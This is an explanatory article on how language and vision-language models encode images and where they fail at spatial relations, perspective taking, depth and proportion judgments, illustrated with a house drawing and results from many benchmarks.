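# Spatial reasoning failures in large language and vision-language models: relations, proportions and assembling parts into a whole

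## What a model receives when it is shown a drawing

Spatial reasoning failures are mistakes that AI models make about where things are, how large they are relative to one another, and how parts make up a whole. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Both write fluently about houses, maps and machines but sometimes make mistakes such as putting a window on the wrong side of a door. As of October 2026, OpenAI warns that its vision models, including GPT-6 Astra, struggle with precise localization, such as reading the positions on a chessboard. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* describes Claude's coordinates as approximate.

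An example drawing shows the front of a house in outline on a canvas of 512 by 512 pixels. The wall is a square 320 pixels on a side. A door 48 pixels wide and 96 high stands on the wall's bottom edge, towards the left. A window of 24 by 24 pixels is towards the upper right.

Questions about this house test three abilities. The first is judging spatial relations, or where things are relative to each other. The window is inside the wall, above and to the right of the door, and the door touches the wall's bottom edge. The second is judging proportions, the ratios between sizes in the same drawing. The door is twice as high as it is wide, and the window is half as wide as the door. The third is assembly, which means placing parts so that they form a required whole, as when someone supplies the wall, door and window as separate pieces and asks for the house. A model may put the window on the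 correct side of the door but draw it twice as wide as it should be. Assembly leaves the least room for error because every piece must have both the right position and the right size.

The same error matters more for a small part than a large one. Misplacing one edge by 8 pixels changes the wall's width by 2.5%, which few people would notice, but it changes the window's width by a third.

### From pixels to visual tokens

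A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers. An image has to take a similar form before the model can use it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) split an image into small squares, called patches, and treated them as a sequence, like the words in a sentence. With 16-pixel patches, the house canvas becomes 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in total. The door fills exactly 18 of them, and the window is one and a half patches wide.

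The model's vision encoder turns these patches into lists of numbers. It first computes one list for each patch from the patch's 768 raw pixel values (16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each). Many layers of attention then update each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others, so the numbers for a piece of window frame come to reflect the wall around it.

The connector then converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers of the length the language model requires, and it usually merges neighbouring patches. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network to compress each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token. *Molmo2* (2026) describes a connector that pools 2 by 2 patches for a still image and 3 by 3 for a video frame, to save tokens. Google's Gemma 3 compresses more than this. It cuts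 an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model receives the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question and writes its answer token by token.

For the house, merging 2 by 2 leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The window is narrower than one token. The commercial models work at about the same scale. Claude uses one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, or 361 for this canvas, and GPT-6 Astra uses 256 patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

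Most systems also shrink images that exceed their token budget. On Anthropic's standard tier, a drawing of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819 before Claude processes it, and a window drawn 24 pixels wide shrinks to about 9. On the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models, the same window shrinks to about 16.

Detail smaller than a patch can survive encoding. A patch's 768 pixel values include the exact column where the window's outline ends, and the list of numbers that the encoder computes from them is typically about as long, so it has room for such detail. *MolmoPoint* (2026) describes a model that points at things by selecting visual tokens instead of writing out coordinates. The model picks a token that covers 28 by 28 pixels, then one of the four patches behind that token, then a location within the patch, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels. The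 developers found it important to give the language model the selected patch's own numbers, from before the four patches were pooled into one token. Merging patches does seem to make fine detail harder to recover.

Some recent models drop the separate encoder and send patches almost straight into the language model. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists Gemma4-12B and Inkling as examples. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) compares a model trained both ways and reports that the choice barely changed its scores on text (52.57 without a pretrained encoder, 52.75 with one) but made a substantial difference on images. It also cites other work in which encoder-free models do worse. For now, a pretrained encoder still helps with images, and how it is trained matters.

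### What matching captions rewards

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for that training. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of images and their captions. The image encoder produces one list of numbers for each whole image, and the text encoder produces one for each whole caption. The training procedure computes the similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j in the batch, and adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs come out most similar. For image i, the quantity to minimize is

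−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A mirrored term does the same for each caption. SigLIP, the family of encoders in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, replaces this contest with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair, but the task is still to match whole images with whole captions.

Location matters to this objective only when it helps tell one caption from another, and it seldom does. *What's left can't be right* (2023) gives the example of a caption about a tiger on the left side. If the batch contains only one tiger, the word "tiger" is enough to match the caption to its image. "Left" would help only if the batch also contained a tiger on the right. Captions also rarely use such words. About one in 500 captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, contains "left" or "right". Kamath, Hessel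 and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the web collection behind an open version of CLIP. Many of those are ambiguous, since "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture.

Kamath and colleagues photographed household objects on, under, left of and right of a table, and had four CLIP variants choose among captions that differed only in the preposition. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers recoloured the objects and offered a choice of four colours instead, the models scored 100%.

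Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, found a similar imbalance in CLIP's text encoder. They changed one word in a caption and then used a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from another model's internal numbers, to recover the new word from the caption's single list. The probe recovered 94% of the signal available from a plain count of the caption's words when the changed word was a colour, and 19% when it was a spatial relation. This matters for images too, because the image encoder learns by matching these lists. If "on" and "beneath" yield nearly the same list, recording the difference barely helps it match them. But part of the loss comes from packing several sentences into one list, since the figure for relations rose to 52% when the caption was cut down to the edited sentence.

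CLIP's near-chance scores do not carry over directly to the vision-language models that contain it, because these models usually use the encoder's separate numbers for each patch rather than the single summary that CLIP compares with captions. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that such encoders still discard local geometry and fine spatial structure. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by swapping one encoder for another, and found that the choice of encoder strongly affects spatial scores but does not fully explain the failures.

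### Position in one dimension and in two

Attention by itself takes no account of order. Without position information, the 1,024 patches of the house would be an unordered set, with a door and a window somewhere among them. Position encoding gives the model each token's place in a sequence or an image.

Language models need only one dimension, because text is a line. The usual method, rotary position encoding, works on the two lists of numbers that attention compares, a query q from one token and a key k from the other. It rotates each list through angles proportional to the token's position m. When the model compares tokens i and j, the two rotations partly cancel, and the score

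s(i, j) = qᵢᵀ R(mⱼ − mᵢ) kⱼ

depends on position only through the distance between the tokens. R here stands for the rotation.

When an image enters a model as a single line of patches, the distance between two patches in that line does not show whether one is to the left or right of the other. If the patches of the house are numbered row by row from zero in a grid 32 patches wide, the window's upper left patch, in row 14 and column 21, is number 469, and a patch at the top of the door, in row 24 and column 10, is number 778. The door patch is 309 positions later, which here means ten rows down and 11 columns to the left. Starting from a patch near the left edge, the same 309 positions lead nine rows down and 21 columns to the right. To work out the direction, the model has to combine the distance with the starting column and the width of the grid, which changes with the size of the image.

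Two-dimensional encoding gives each patch a row and a column. Some of the rotations depend on the difference in rows and others on the difference in columns, so the step from window to door is (10, −11). Qwen2-VL adopted two-dimensional rotations in its encoder, which also let it accept images of any size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Its language model uses a related scheme with a third coordinate for time, in which words must have coordinates even though they have no row or column. In *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of rows and columns among patches and of spatial offsets between words and patches, training models with each switched on or off. Rows and columns among patches helped the models tie words to exact regions of the image. Spatial offsets between words and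 patches added little and sometimes did harm.

Two-dimensional encoding does not eliminate the failures, though. When Alam and colleagues added it to otherwise identical models, some spatial scores rose and others fell. *Where's the Chicken?* (Pyo and Chiang, 2026) cites research suggesting that one reason is that the numbers describing a patch's content inside the model are so much larger than the position signal that they obscure it.

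### Space without an image

A language model that reads only text can still meet the house in several forms. Words give relations and little else: "a small window above and to the right of the door" leaves the sizes open. Coordinates give everything to the pixel. Drawing code does the same in a standard form, most commonly SVG, a text format for pictures that web browsers can display. In SVG the wall, the door and the window are three lines:

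```
<rect x="96" y="160" width="320" height="320"/>
<rect x="144" y="384" width="48" height="96"/>
<rect x="336" y="224" width="24" height="24"/>
```

Here x and y mark a rectangle's upper left corner, measured from the upper left corner of the canvas, and y grows downward. The window is above the door because 224 is less than 384. None of the relations appears explicitly in the text, so the model has to work them out by arithmetic. It must also account for the direction of the y axis, because y grows upward on school graphs.

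Vision-language models also often answer in coordinates, which users can misapply even when the model has located the target correctly. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude's coordinates refer to the image after resizing. On the standard tier, a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1307, so applying the returned coordinates directly to the original scan gives positions that are off by up to 14% of the page.

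### Where an answer can go wrong

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer about the window because of a failure in encoding the image, passing the information on, or using it. If the encoder's output does not record the window's position, no later part of the model can recover it. Even if the output does record it, the connector may lose it. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) treats this loss as a limit on the whole system, since the language model can reason only over what reaches it. The position may also reach the language model intact but have no effect on the answer. Pyo and Chiang describe models that answer that the clouds are above the grass in an upside-down picture, because that is the likely arrangement in language.

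Success at the last stage depends on a sequence of steps inside the language model. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that information about an object's location moves from the image tokens to the word for that object in the question, and that the model then uses the information there to reason.

The remedy depends on the stage at which the failure occurs. A sharper image may fix an encoding failure but won't help a model that already has the information and doesn't use it. Text-only tests help separate these cases because SVG input bypasses the image encoder and connector, so a wrong answer about those three rectangles can come only from how the model uses the text it received.

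### How tests keep score

A score has to be compared with the chance level, which is what guessing would get: 25% with four options and 50% with two. One of the CLIP models that Kamath and colleagues tested scored 26.1% on their photographs, about what guessing would get. Mugs usually stand on tables, so a model that has learned only this would do well on ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore photographed every pair of objects in all four arrangements, so a model that relies on the usual arrangement would also score 25%. They also scored each set of four as a whole, giving credit only when a model got all four arrangements right, which random guessing would achieve about once in 256 sets.

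Set scoring is a form of exact match, which counts an answer only if every element is right. Exact match penalizes long answers. If a model places each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole arrangement right only about 60% of the time. A low exact-match score may therefore come from a model that is nearly right or from one that is wrong about everything, so it helps to have the score for single elements as well.

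A common way to compare two shapes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A score of 1 means the shapes are identical. If the house's window shifts 8 pixels sideways, its score falls to 0.5, while the same shift lowers the wall's score only to 0.95.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same questions. For Kamath and colleagues' photographs it was 100%, but the volunteers had graduate training in language processing and were asked whether the correct caption was the obvious choice. The result shows that the questions are fair, but it is weaker evidence of how well a hurried member of the public would do. On harder tasks, such as reading an engineering drawing, experts and laypeople can score so differently that the choice of group determines whether a model looks better or worse than "humans".

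## Asking where things are in relation to one another

The simplest spatial question about the house is whether the door is left of the window. The correct answer is yes, but a model that says so may not have looked at the drawing. It would be right half the time by guessing, and every time if it said yes to everything. Researchers therefore change the picture or the wording and check that the answer changes only when it should.

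### Pictures that differ only in the relation

Mirroring the house drawing swaps left and right and changes nothing else. The wall stays in place because it is centered on the canvas. The door moves from x = 144 to x = 320 and the window from x = 336 to x = 152, and both keep their heights and sizes. The answer to the question changes to no. A model that answers yes to both drawings scores 50%, and it takes both drawings to show that the model ignored the layout.

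What's Up, a 2023 test by Kamath and colleagues, follows the same principle with 820 household photographs in sets of four. Some sets show an object in different positions around a table. About half the photographs show two objects of similar size on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other, and none of these arrangements is more usual than another. The best of the 18 models tested was BLIP-VQA, an early vision-language model with extra training in answering questions about images. It chose the right caption for 47.8% of the photographs, less than half the score that people got. Some models picked the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

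Some of the errors came from vocabulary. When the researchers asked two versions of CLIP to choose between "A behind B" and "B behind A", the models averaged 52%, where guessing gives 50%. With the wording "B with A in the background", the average rose to 67%. "Background" appears in 0.84% of the captions in LAION, four times as often as all the prepositions in the study combined. A model can therefore score low on "behind" because it hasn't learned the word, even if it detects which object is farther away.

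A high score can also mislead. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-1, a 2018 language model that takes no images, scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions of an earlier test. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) proposes checking for this by replacing the image with a grey rectangle of the same size and asking again. In its tests, accuracy on above and below was 59% with the picture and 60% without it, so those answers came from prior expectations rather than the image. Left and right answers did depend on the picture. On front and behind, accuracy was 31% with the picture and 45% without, so the model was using something in the image but was misled by it.

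Small models still fail the mirror test. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 383 left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 73.1%, but it answered "left" to 71.0% of the questions, when "left" was correct for 47.8%, and on 46.0% it gave the same answer to the picture and to its mirror image. In CV-Bench "left" is also always option A, so a preference for the first option would look like a preference for left.

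The newer Qwen3-VL-4B, also a small model, scored 93.2% on the same questions. Cui and colleagues also tested it on 206 left-right photographs from What's Up, using the original and a mirrored copy of each, and it got both versions right for 203 of them. The photographs have been public since 2023, so they may have been in its training data, though the mirrored copies probably weren't.

### Questions that mean the same

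In the original house, the door is left of the window, which settles the answers to four questions. "Is the door left of the window?" and "Is the window right of the door?" should both be answered yes, and "Is the window left of the door?" and "Is the door right of the window?" should both be answered no. If a model answers yes to the first question and no to the second, it contradicts itself, and a tester can detect this without an answer key.

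In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this with a set of computer-generated pictures called TableTest. They placed every possible pair of 64 unrelated objects, such as a blender and a cupcake, side by side on a table in both orders, for a total of 4,032 images. They then tested three open models on the same left-right fact in eight forms. The models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, could each name at least 96% of the objects when shown alone, so recognition was not the obstacle. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the eight forms.

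| Task | InstructBLIP | Idefics2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true or false | 50 | 95 | 86 |
| Choose a true statement out of four | 16 | 84 | 86 |
| Choose a false statement out of four | 38 | 43 | 44 |
| "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" | 51 | 85 | 98 |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 36 | 39 | 26 |
| Fill in one object: "The … is on the left side of the table" | 47 | 89 | 88 |
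| Fill in the relation: "A is to the … of B" | 52 | 84 | 74 |

Guessing would score 50% on each of the first four tasks. Llama 3.2 was nearly perfect when the question asked it to choose between left and right, but failed on three out of four images when it had to name both objects in the right order. All three models scored worse than guessing when asked to choose a false statement, although identifying the true statements is enough to identify the false ones.

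Across the models, accuracy on true-or-false questions was 88% when the statement was true and 66% when it was false. In the last task, InstructBLIP was right 92% of the time when the sentence began with the left-hand object and 12% when it began with the right-hand one, which is close to what it would score by writing "left" every time. When Khemlani and colleagues replaced each picture with two sentences describing which object was on which side, Llama 3.2 scored between 85% and 99% on all eight tasks. So the model could mostly handle the wordings but could not reliably extract the relation from the image.

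These are small models from 2023 and 2024. In *SPINBENCH*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 43 models, asking about left and right, front and behind, or near and far, and then reversing or rephrasing each question. They measured consistency, the share of question pairs in which a model gets both questions right or both wrong. GPT-5 scored highest, at 97.1%, and SpaceThinker-3B, which was specially trained in spatial reasoning, scored lowest, at 11.1%. Random answers to two-option questions would be consistent about half the time, so 11.1% suggests a fixed habit, such as always answering "left", which gets one question of each reversed pair right and the other wrong.

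A milder form of the habit persists in better models. Cui and colleagues found that in most of the remaining left-right errors, the models they tested gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For the house, such a model would say both that the door is left of the window and that the window is left of the door. It may have located both objects but lost track of which one the question was about.

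Scores also depend on the form of the answer. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, with an average of 21 objects per image, more than half of them partly hidden. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional shape. With four options to choose from, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93% and people scored 87.57%. With free answers instead of options, the best model was GPT-5-mini, which scored 40.93%, down from 54.29% with options, and people scored 64.93%.

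People therefore lost 23 points and GPT-5-mini lost 13. This suggests some questions allow more than one reasonable reply, or that the marking was strict, so the 33-point gap on multiple choice is the more reliable comparison. GPT-5-mini did best on relative position, answering 62.74% of 212 questions correctly. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

### Whose left

The house faces the viewer. The window is on the right for someone looking at the drawing, but on the left for someone looking out from the doorway. "The window is left of the door" is therefore false in the viewer's frame of reference and true in the house's own. Linguists call the viewer's frame relative and the object's own frame intrinsic.

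*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) explains that English speakers can use both frames of reference but usually prefer the relative one, with a convention called reflection. A ball has no front, so they treat it as if it were facing them. "In front of the ball" then means on the side nearer the viewer, while left and right stay the viewer's own. A question that does not name its frame may have two defensible answers, and a benchmark that accepts only one marks the other as an error. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using the viewer's perspective throughout.

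Naming the frame does not guarantee that a model will use it. Zhang and colleagues showed models two photographs of a person's face, before and after a turn, and asked which way the person had turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. The accuracies given here are converted from the paper's scores, which correct for guessing between two options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 97% right from the viewer's perspective but only about 17% from the person's own. Guessing would get 50%, so the model was evidently reading the turn correctly but reporting it from the viewer's perspective. GPT-5 got 81% from the viewer's perspective and 78% from the person's own. Human participants had the opposite bias to Gemini's, getting about 62% from the viewer's perspective and about 80% from the person's own.

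### What the newest models get right in a single view

Recent models are close to reliable at telling left from right from the viewer's position. In October, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.7% for Gemini 3.8 on 12 left-right cases, each run five times, a difference of one answer in 60. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), published in November, tested models on 500 questions about 20 scenes. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.77% of the relative-position questions correctly, GPT-5 90.36% and GPT-4o 77.11%. Those percentages correspond to 83 questions, so GPT-6 Astra is two answers ahead of GPT-5, and most of the improvement since GPT-4o came before 2026.

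Models score lower on harder sets of questions. *SpatialChain* (2026), whose test questions lean towards complex scenes, reports that Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions, with more than 300 of each. It scored 93% on "in front of" questions. The paper suggests this is because models can often guess what is in front of what from how people usually describe such things, but can't do this with left and right.

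Models are still less reliable at judging depth. *FlowBench* (2026), also from November, tested GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort with questions about real photographs. It scored 93.0% overall but 81.9% on questions about which of several things is nearer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82.8% on depth order, and 79.3% when given more room to reason. Each category has between 16 and 105 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but both models are weak on depth. In *Ropedia Xperience 2*, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on depth, at 91.57%, which is still below the 97.59% of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

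GPT-6 Astra answered 97.59% of the height questions in that set correctly, but given the grey-rectangle result, a height score needs a control before it is strong evidence about vision. An easy control is to redraw the house with the window lower than the top of the door, or turn the house upside down, and ask again. Containment has had less attention. What's Up has no "inside" photographs, SpinBench leaves containment out, and TableTest offered "inside of" only as a wrong option, so none of these scores shows whether a model can recognize that the window is within the wall.

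Among simple questions, the weak point is which way an object faces. On the six object-facing cases in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, GPT-6 Astra got 50.0% (9 of 18 answers) and Claude Fable got 72.2% (13 of 18). That is too few answers to rank the two models, but enough to show that neither is reliable on this question. The intrinsic frame depends on facing direction, because you need to know where an object's front is to work out its own left.

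### From another place, or after a move

Some questions are about how a scene would look from another position. In a view from behind, left and right swap, as do near and far, so a model can answer by reversing the relations it sees. A view from the side is harder because near and far become left and right, and vice versa. In an example from SpinBench, a meat can is near the viewer and a pudding box is farther away. Someone looking across the table from its left side sees the pudding box on the left and the meat can on the right.

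Zhang and colleagues tested both cases. For the view from behind, GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on every question. For the views from the left and right, GPT-5 fell to about 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 58%. Guessing gives 50% on these questions, and people reach about 94%. Both models scored above 94% on left-right questions from the original view. Across all of SpinBench's tasks, GPT-5 scored 78.5%, the highest of the models, and people scored 91.2%.

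Some versions of the question stated the original relation in words, so the picture was no longer necessary. Even then, GPT-5 scored only about 76% on the side views. On the view from behind, InternVL3-1B, Gemma 3 4B and two other small models were right less than 10% of the time, which suggests that they repeated the stated relation without reversing it. Sixteen of 39 models scored below chance on this view, and seven, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above 95%. Models can evidently learn to reverse a relation in words, but this ability does not carry over to the quarter turn that the side views require.

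A later model did no better on a different set of questions. In *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 31.43% of perspective questions and 42.86% of questions about relationships, while people correctly answered 91.43% and 88.57%. These scores are all multiples of 1/35, so each is probably based on a few dozen questions.

Moving an object creates another kind of unseen arrangement. A person can look at the house, imagine the window on the far side of the door, and say what is then left of what. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,862 such questions, built from three-dimensional scans of 182 real rooms. The model gets photographs of a room, often from several positions, and a sentence describing a change. It then has to say which relation would hold afterwards. Some questions move, turn or remove one object, some turn the whole room, and some describe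 no change. Directions are divided into eight horizontal sectors plus above and below, which is finer than left or right. In most questions with a change, the correct relation also changes, so repeating the old answer fails.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of 21 models with 58.0%, against 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random answers. GPT-5.6-Luna came fifth, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable were not tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% when nothing changed, 45.3% when one object was changed, and 69.4% when the whole room was turned. Part of the gap between the last two scores may be an artefact, because turning everything together does not change each object's relation to its neighbours, as measured in that object's own frame.

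General-purpose models again did worst in the object's own frame. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 48.3% in it, 53.9% in the camera's frame and 58.4% in a frame fixed to the room. Supplying the objects' positions as text raised the commercial models' average by 30.7 points. This suggests that the main obstacle was reading the layout from the photographs, since the models could often carry out the move once the layout was explicit. Fine-tuning on questions of the same kind raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 34.0% to 65.7%.

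*FlowBench* separates imagining a change from seeing it by showing the model a picture of either the scene before the change or the outcome. On real photographs, GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better with the outcome picture (93.0%) than with the earlier one (89.9%). On simulated scenes the outcome picture did not help, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 56.6% without it and 51.7% with it. A model that fails even when shown the outcome has trouble reading the scene rather than imagining the change.

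The strongest models have the same trouble when they compare several views of one place. In *Same Space or Not* (October 2026), a model sees four pictures of a scene and has to find the one that contradicts the others. People chose correctly 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of contradiction. It found the odd picture in 92.08% of cases when two objects had swapped places, 27.20% when an object had moved, and 7.23% when an object had turned on the spot.

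Swapping two objects changes which one is to the left of the other. Moving an object slightly may change only distances, and turning it changes only the direction it faces. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (November 2026), which had models rebuild scenes from several views, found the same imbalance. Models recovered the relative layout better than the actual distances in all 54 combinations of model and scene type, including those with GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing model.

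## Asking how long, how large and in what proportion

A model can put the door on the correct side of the window and still get the size of either one wrong. In the example drawing the door is 96 pixels high and the wall 320, so the door is 30% of the wall's height. An answer of 32% is nearly right and an answer of 60% is badly wrong, but counting only exact answers would mark both as wrong. Tests of size therefore measure how far off each answer is.

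### Cleveland and McGill's error

The usual measure comes from the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who in 1984 showed people charts and asked what percentage one part was of another. They scored each answer by its log absolute error:

log₂( |judged percent − true percent| + 1/8 )

If a door is 30% of the wall's height and a model's estimate is 40%, the estimate is 10 points off and its error score is log₂(10 + 1/8), or about 3.34. An estimate of 50% would score about 4.33, so doubling the mistake adds about 1. The logarithm limits how much a few very wrong answers affect the average. The 1/8 is added because zero has no logarithm, and it gives a perfect answer a score of −3.

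Cleveland and McGill used this error to rank the ways a chart can show a number. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), people read position along a common scale most accurately, then position on unaligned scales, then length, angle and area, with colour last. The door and the wall stand on the same line, so comparing their heights is the easiest kind of judgment and only requires seeing how far up the wall the door reaches. The window starts higher up, so its height is harder to compare with the door's. Judging what share of the wall's area the window covers is harder still.

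These scores are only comparable when the errors are in the same units. If the wrong answer about the door is written as a fraction instead of a percentage, its score is log₂(0.1 + 0.125), or about −2.15, which looks far better than 3.34. This probably explains a surprising result in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), in which Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues repeated the 1984 experiments with GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. They concluded that the models beat people at reading bar charts, with a score of −2.01 for GPT-4o and 1.035 for people. But their prompts asked for answers between 0 and 1, while the human score is based on errors in percentage points. In the same units, GPT-4o's typical error is about 12 points and people's is about 2. They did find that people were better at judging single shapes without a chart. For volume, people scored 5.18 and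 GPT-4o 9.01.

### Stevens's power law

An average error does not show whether an observer is wrong in a regular way. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that people's estimates of loudness, length and many other quantities follow a power law:

response = k × intensityᵃ

The model is answer = k × intensity^a, where intensity is the true size and k is a constant that depends on the observer's units. If a is 1, a line twice as long gets an answer twice as large. If a is below 1, the observer compresses differences, and doubling the line less than doubles the answer. If a is above 1, the observer exaggerates differences. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, doubling the line multiplies the answer by about 2.8. When the observer judges two marks, k cancels out, and the ratio between the answers is the ratio between the true sizes raised to the power a.

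People compress their estimates more than one might expect. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people a single centred line and asked how long it was as a percentage of the longest possible line. The best-fitting exponent was 0.759, which predicts an answer of 40% for a line at 30%, the same mistake as in the example above. For the area of a square the exponent was 0.424, so a square with a quarter of the area of the largest one would get an answer of about 56%. Reporting the square's side instead of its area would give an exponent of 0.5, so many participants may have been doing something close to that.

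### GPT-5.5 on single marks

In October 2026 Yang and Chen, in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, applied Stevens's method to the vision-language model GPT-5.5. The model saw one mark in the middle of a white canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and gave it a number. It then saw a second mark of the same kind and gave it a number on the same scale. Each pair of marks had its own conversation, so answers about one pair could not influence answers about another.

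The study varied 12 properties, one at a time: the length of a line, the area of a circle, the area of a square, the size of an angle, the slope of a line, the number of spikes on a disc (which the paper calls shape), the density of a texture made of lines and of one made of dots, the luminance of a grey square, and the colour of a square on each of three scales common in charts. GPT-5.5 judged 576 targets, 48 for each property.

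| What varied | Fitted exponent | Effect on the answer when the quantity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Length, both areas, angle, line texture | 0.985 to 1.001 | multiplied by 1.98 to 2.00 |
| Dot texture | 0.941 | multiplied by 1.92 |
| Luminance, number of spikes | about 0.88 | multiplied by 1.84 |
| Three colour scales | −0.754 to −0.531 | multiplied by 0.59 to 0.69 |

Yang and Chen left slope out of the fit. For angles, they used either the model's answer or 360° minus that answer, whichever was closer to the true value, so reading 300° as 60° did not count as an error.

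The negative exponents are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 judges size, even though they look like the worst failure. GPT-5.5 saw no legend showing which end of each colour scale the researchers had chosen as high. On the Greys scale, which runs from white for low values to black for high ones, it gave lighter squares higher numbers, as it correctly did when asked about luminance. On the other two scales it seems to have answered with the colour's position on the colour wheel.

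GPT-5.5 estimated lengths and areas better than people do. Its exponent for area was close to 1, and its errors were lower on both kinds of area than on angle, whereas people read angles more accurately than areas. The model may have estimated the side of the square in pixels and squared it, which would avoid the compression seen in people's estimates. The study did not test this explanation, and it covered only one version of one model, from April 2026, at low reasoning effort.

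A model can also have an exponent near 1 and get every length wrong. Suppose it overstates half of all lengths by a fifth and understates the others by a fifth. Its answers still double, on average, when the length doubles, so the exponent stays near 1. For a door that takes up 30% of the wall, it would say 36% or 24%. The study's exponents would barely reflect this scatter, because the second mark could be anywhere from about 1/25 to 25 times the size of the first, and errors of a fifth hardly change the slope of a line fitted over so wide a range. The log errors do reflect scatter, and they were lowest for length, but they rank the variables without showing whether GPT-5.5 could tell a door at 30% of the wall from one at 33%.

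### Several shapes in one picture

A model measuring a single mark on a blank page has nothing to confuse it with, but to compare a door with a wall in a picture of a house, it has to find both, match each measurement to the right one, and divide. *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this with a benchmark called DisTANCE. Each of its 300 pictures contains three to seven coloured circles, triangles and rectangles. A typical question gives the radius of the red circle as 1 unit and asks for the height of the image.

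The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came within 10% of the true value on 23.3% of the questions. Its score was 36% on lengths, 20% on perimeters and 14% on areas. GPT-4o averaged 15.3%. Models trained to reason at length did about as well as the models they were built on. Li and colleagues found that these models usually stated a measurement in one short phrase and used the rest of their reasoning for arithmetic. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to lay a known length along the unknown one step by step, as with a ruler, its share of answers within 10% rose from 8.0% to 64.7%. The training and test pictures were the same kind of synthetic image, so the gain on real drawings may be smaller.

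These models are older than GPT-5.5, so the contrast with its near-perfect exponents may reflect weaker models as well as a harder task. Kumar's *ShapeCodeBench* (2026) helps separate the two a little because it tested GPT-5.5. Each model sees a scene of several shapes and writes a program to redraw it. GPT-5.5 kept most of the layout, with an intersection over union of up to 0.87 between its shapes and the originals. But no vision-language model reproduced more than 2.7% of the scenes exactly, and Kumar traces GPT-5.5's misses to small errors in the numbers it wrote. A linear exponent allows such errors in individual sizes as long as the sizes are about right overall.

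### Reading sizes against an axis

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew the same 1,000 small tables as 14 types of chart and asked ten kinds of question about each. When the values were printed on the chart, GPT-4o scored 85.0% on bar charts and 69.1% on pie charts. The researchers then drew charts that showed values through only one visual property. GPT-4o scored 17.6% when that property was length and 41.2% when it was position along an axis. Position was its best property, as it is for people, but length was the worst of the four tested, below even colour. Charts without an axis are unusual, so part of this weakness with length may come from unfamiliar charts rather than from poor measuring.

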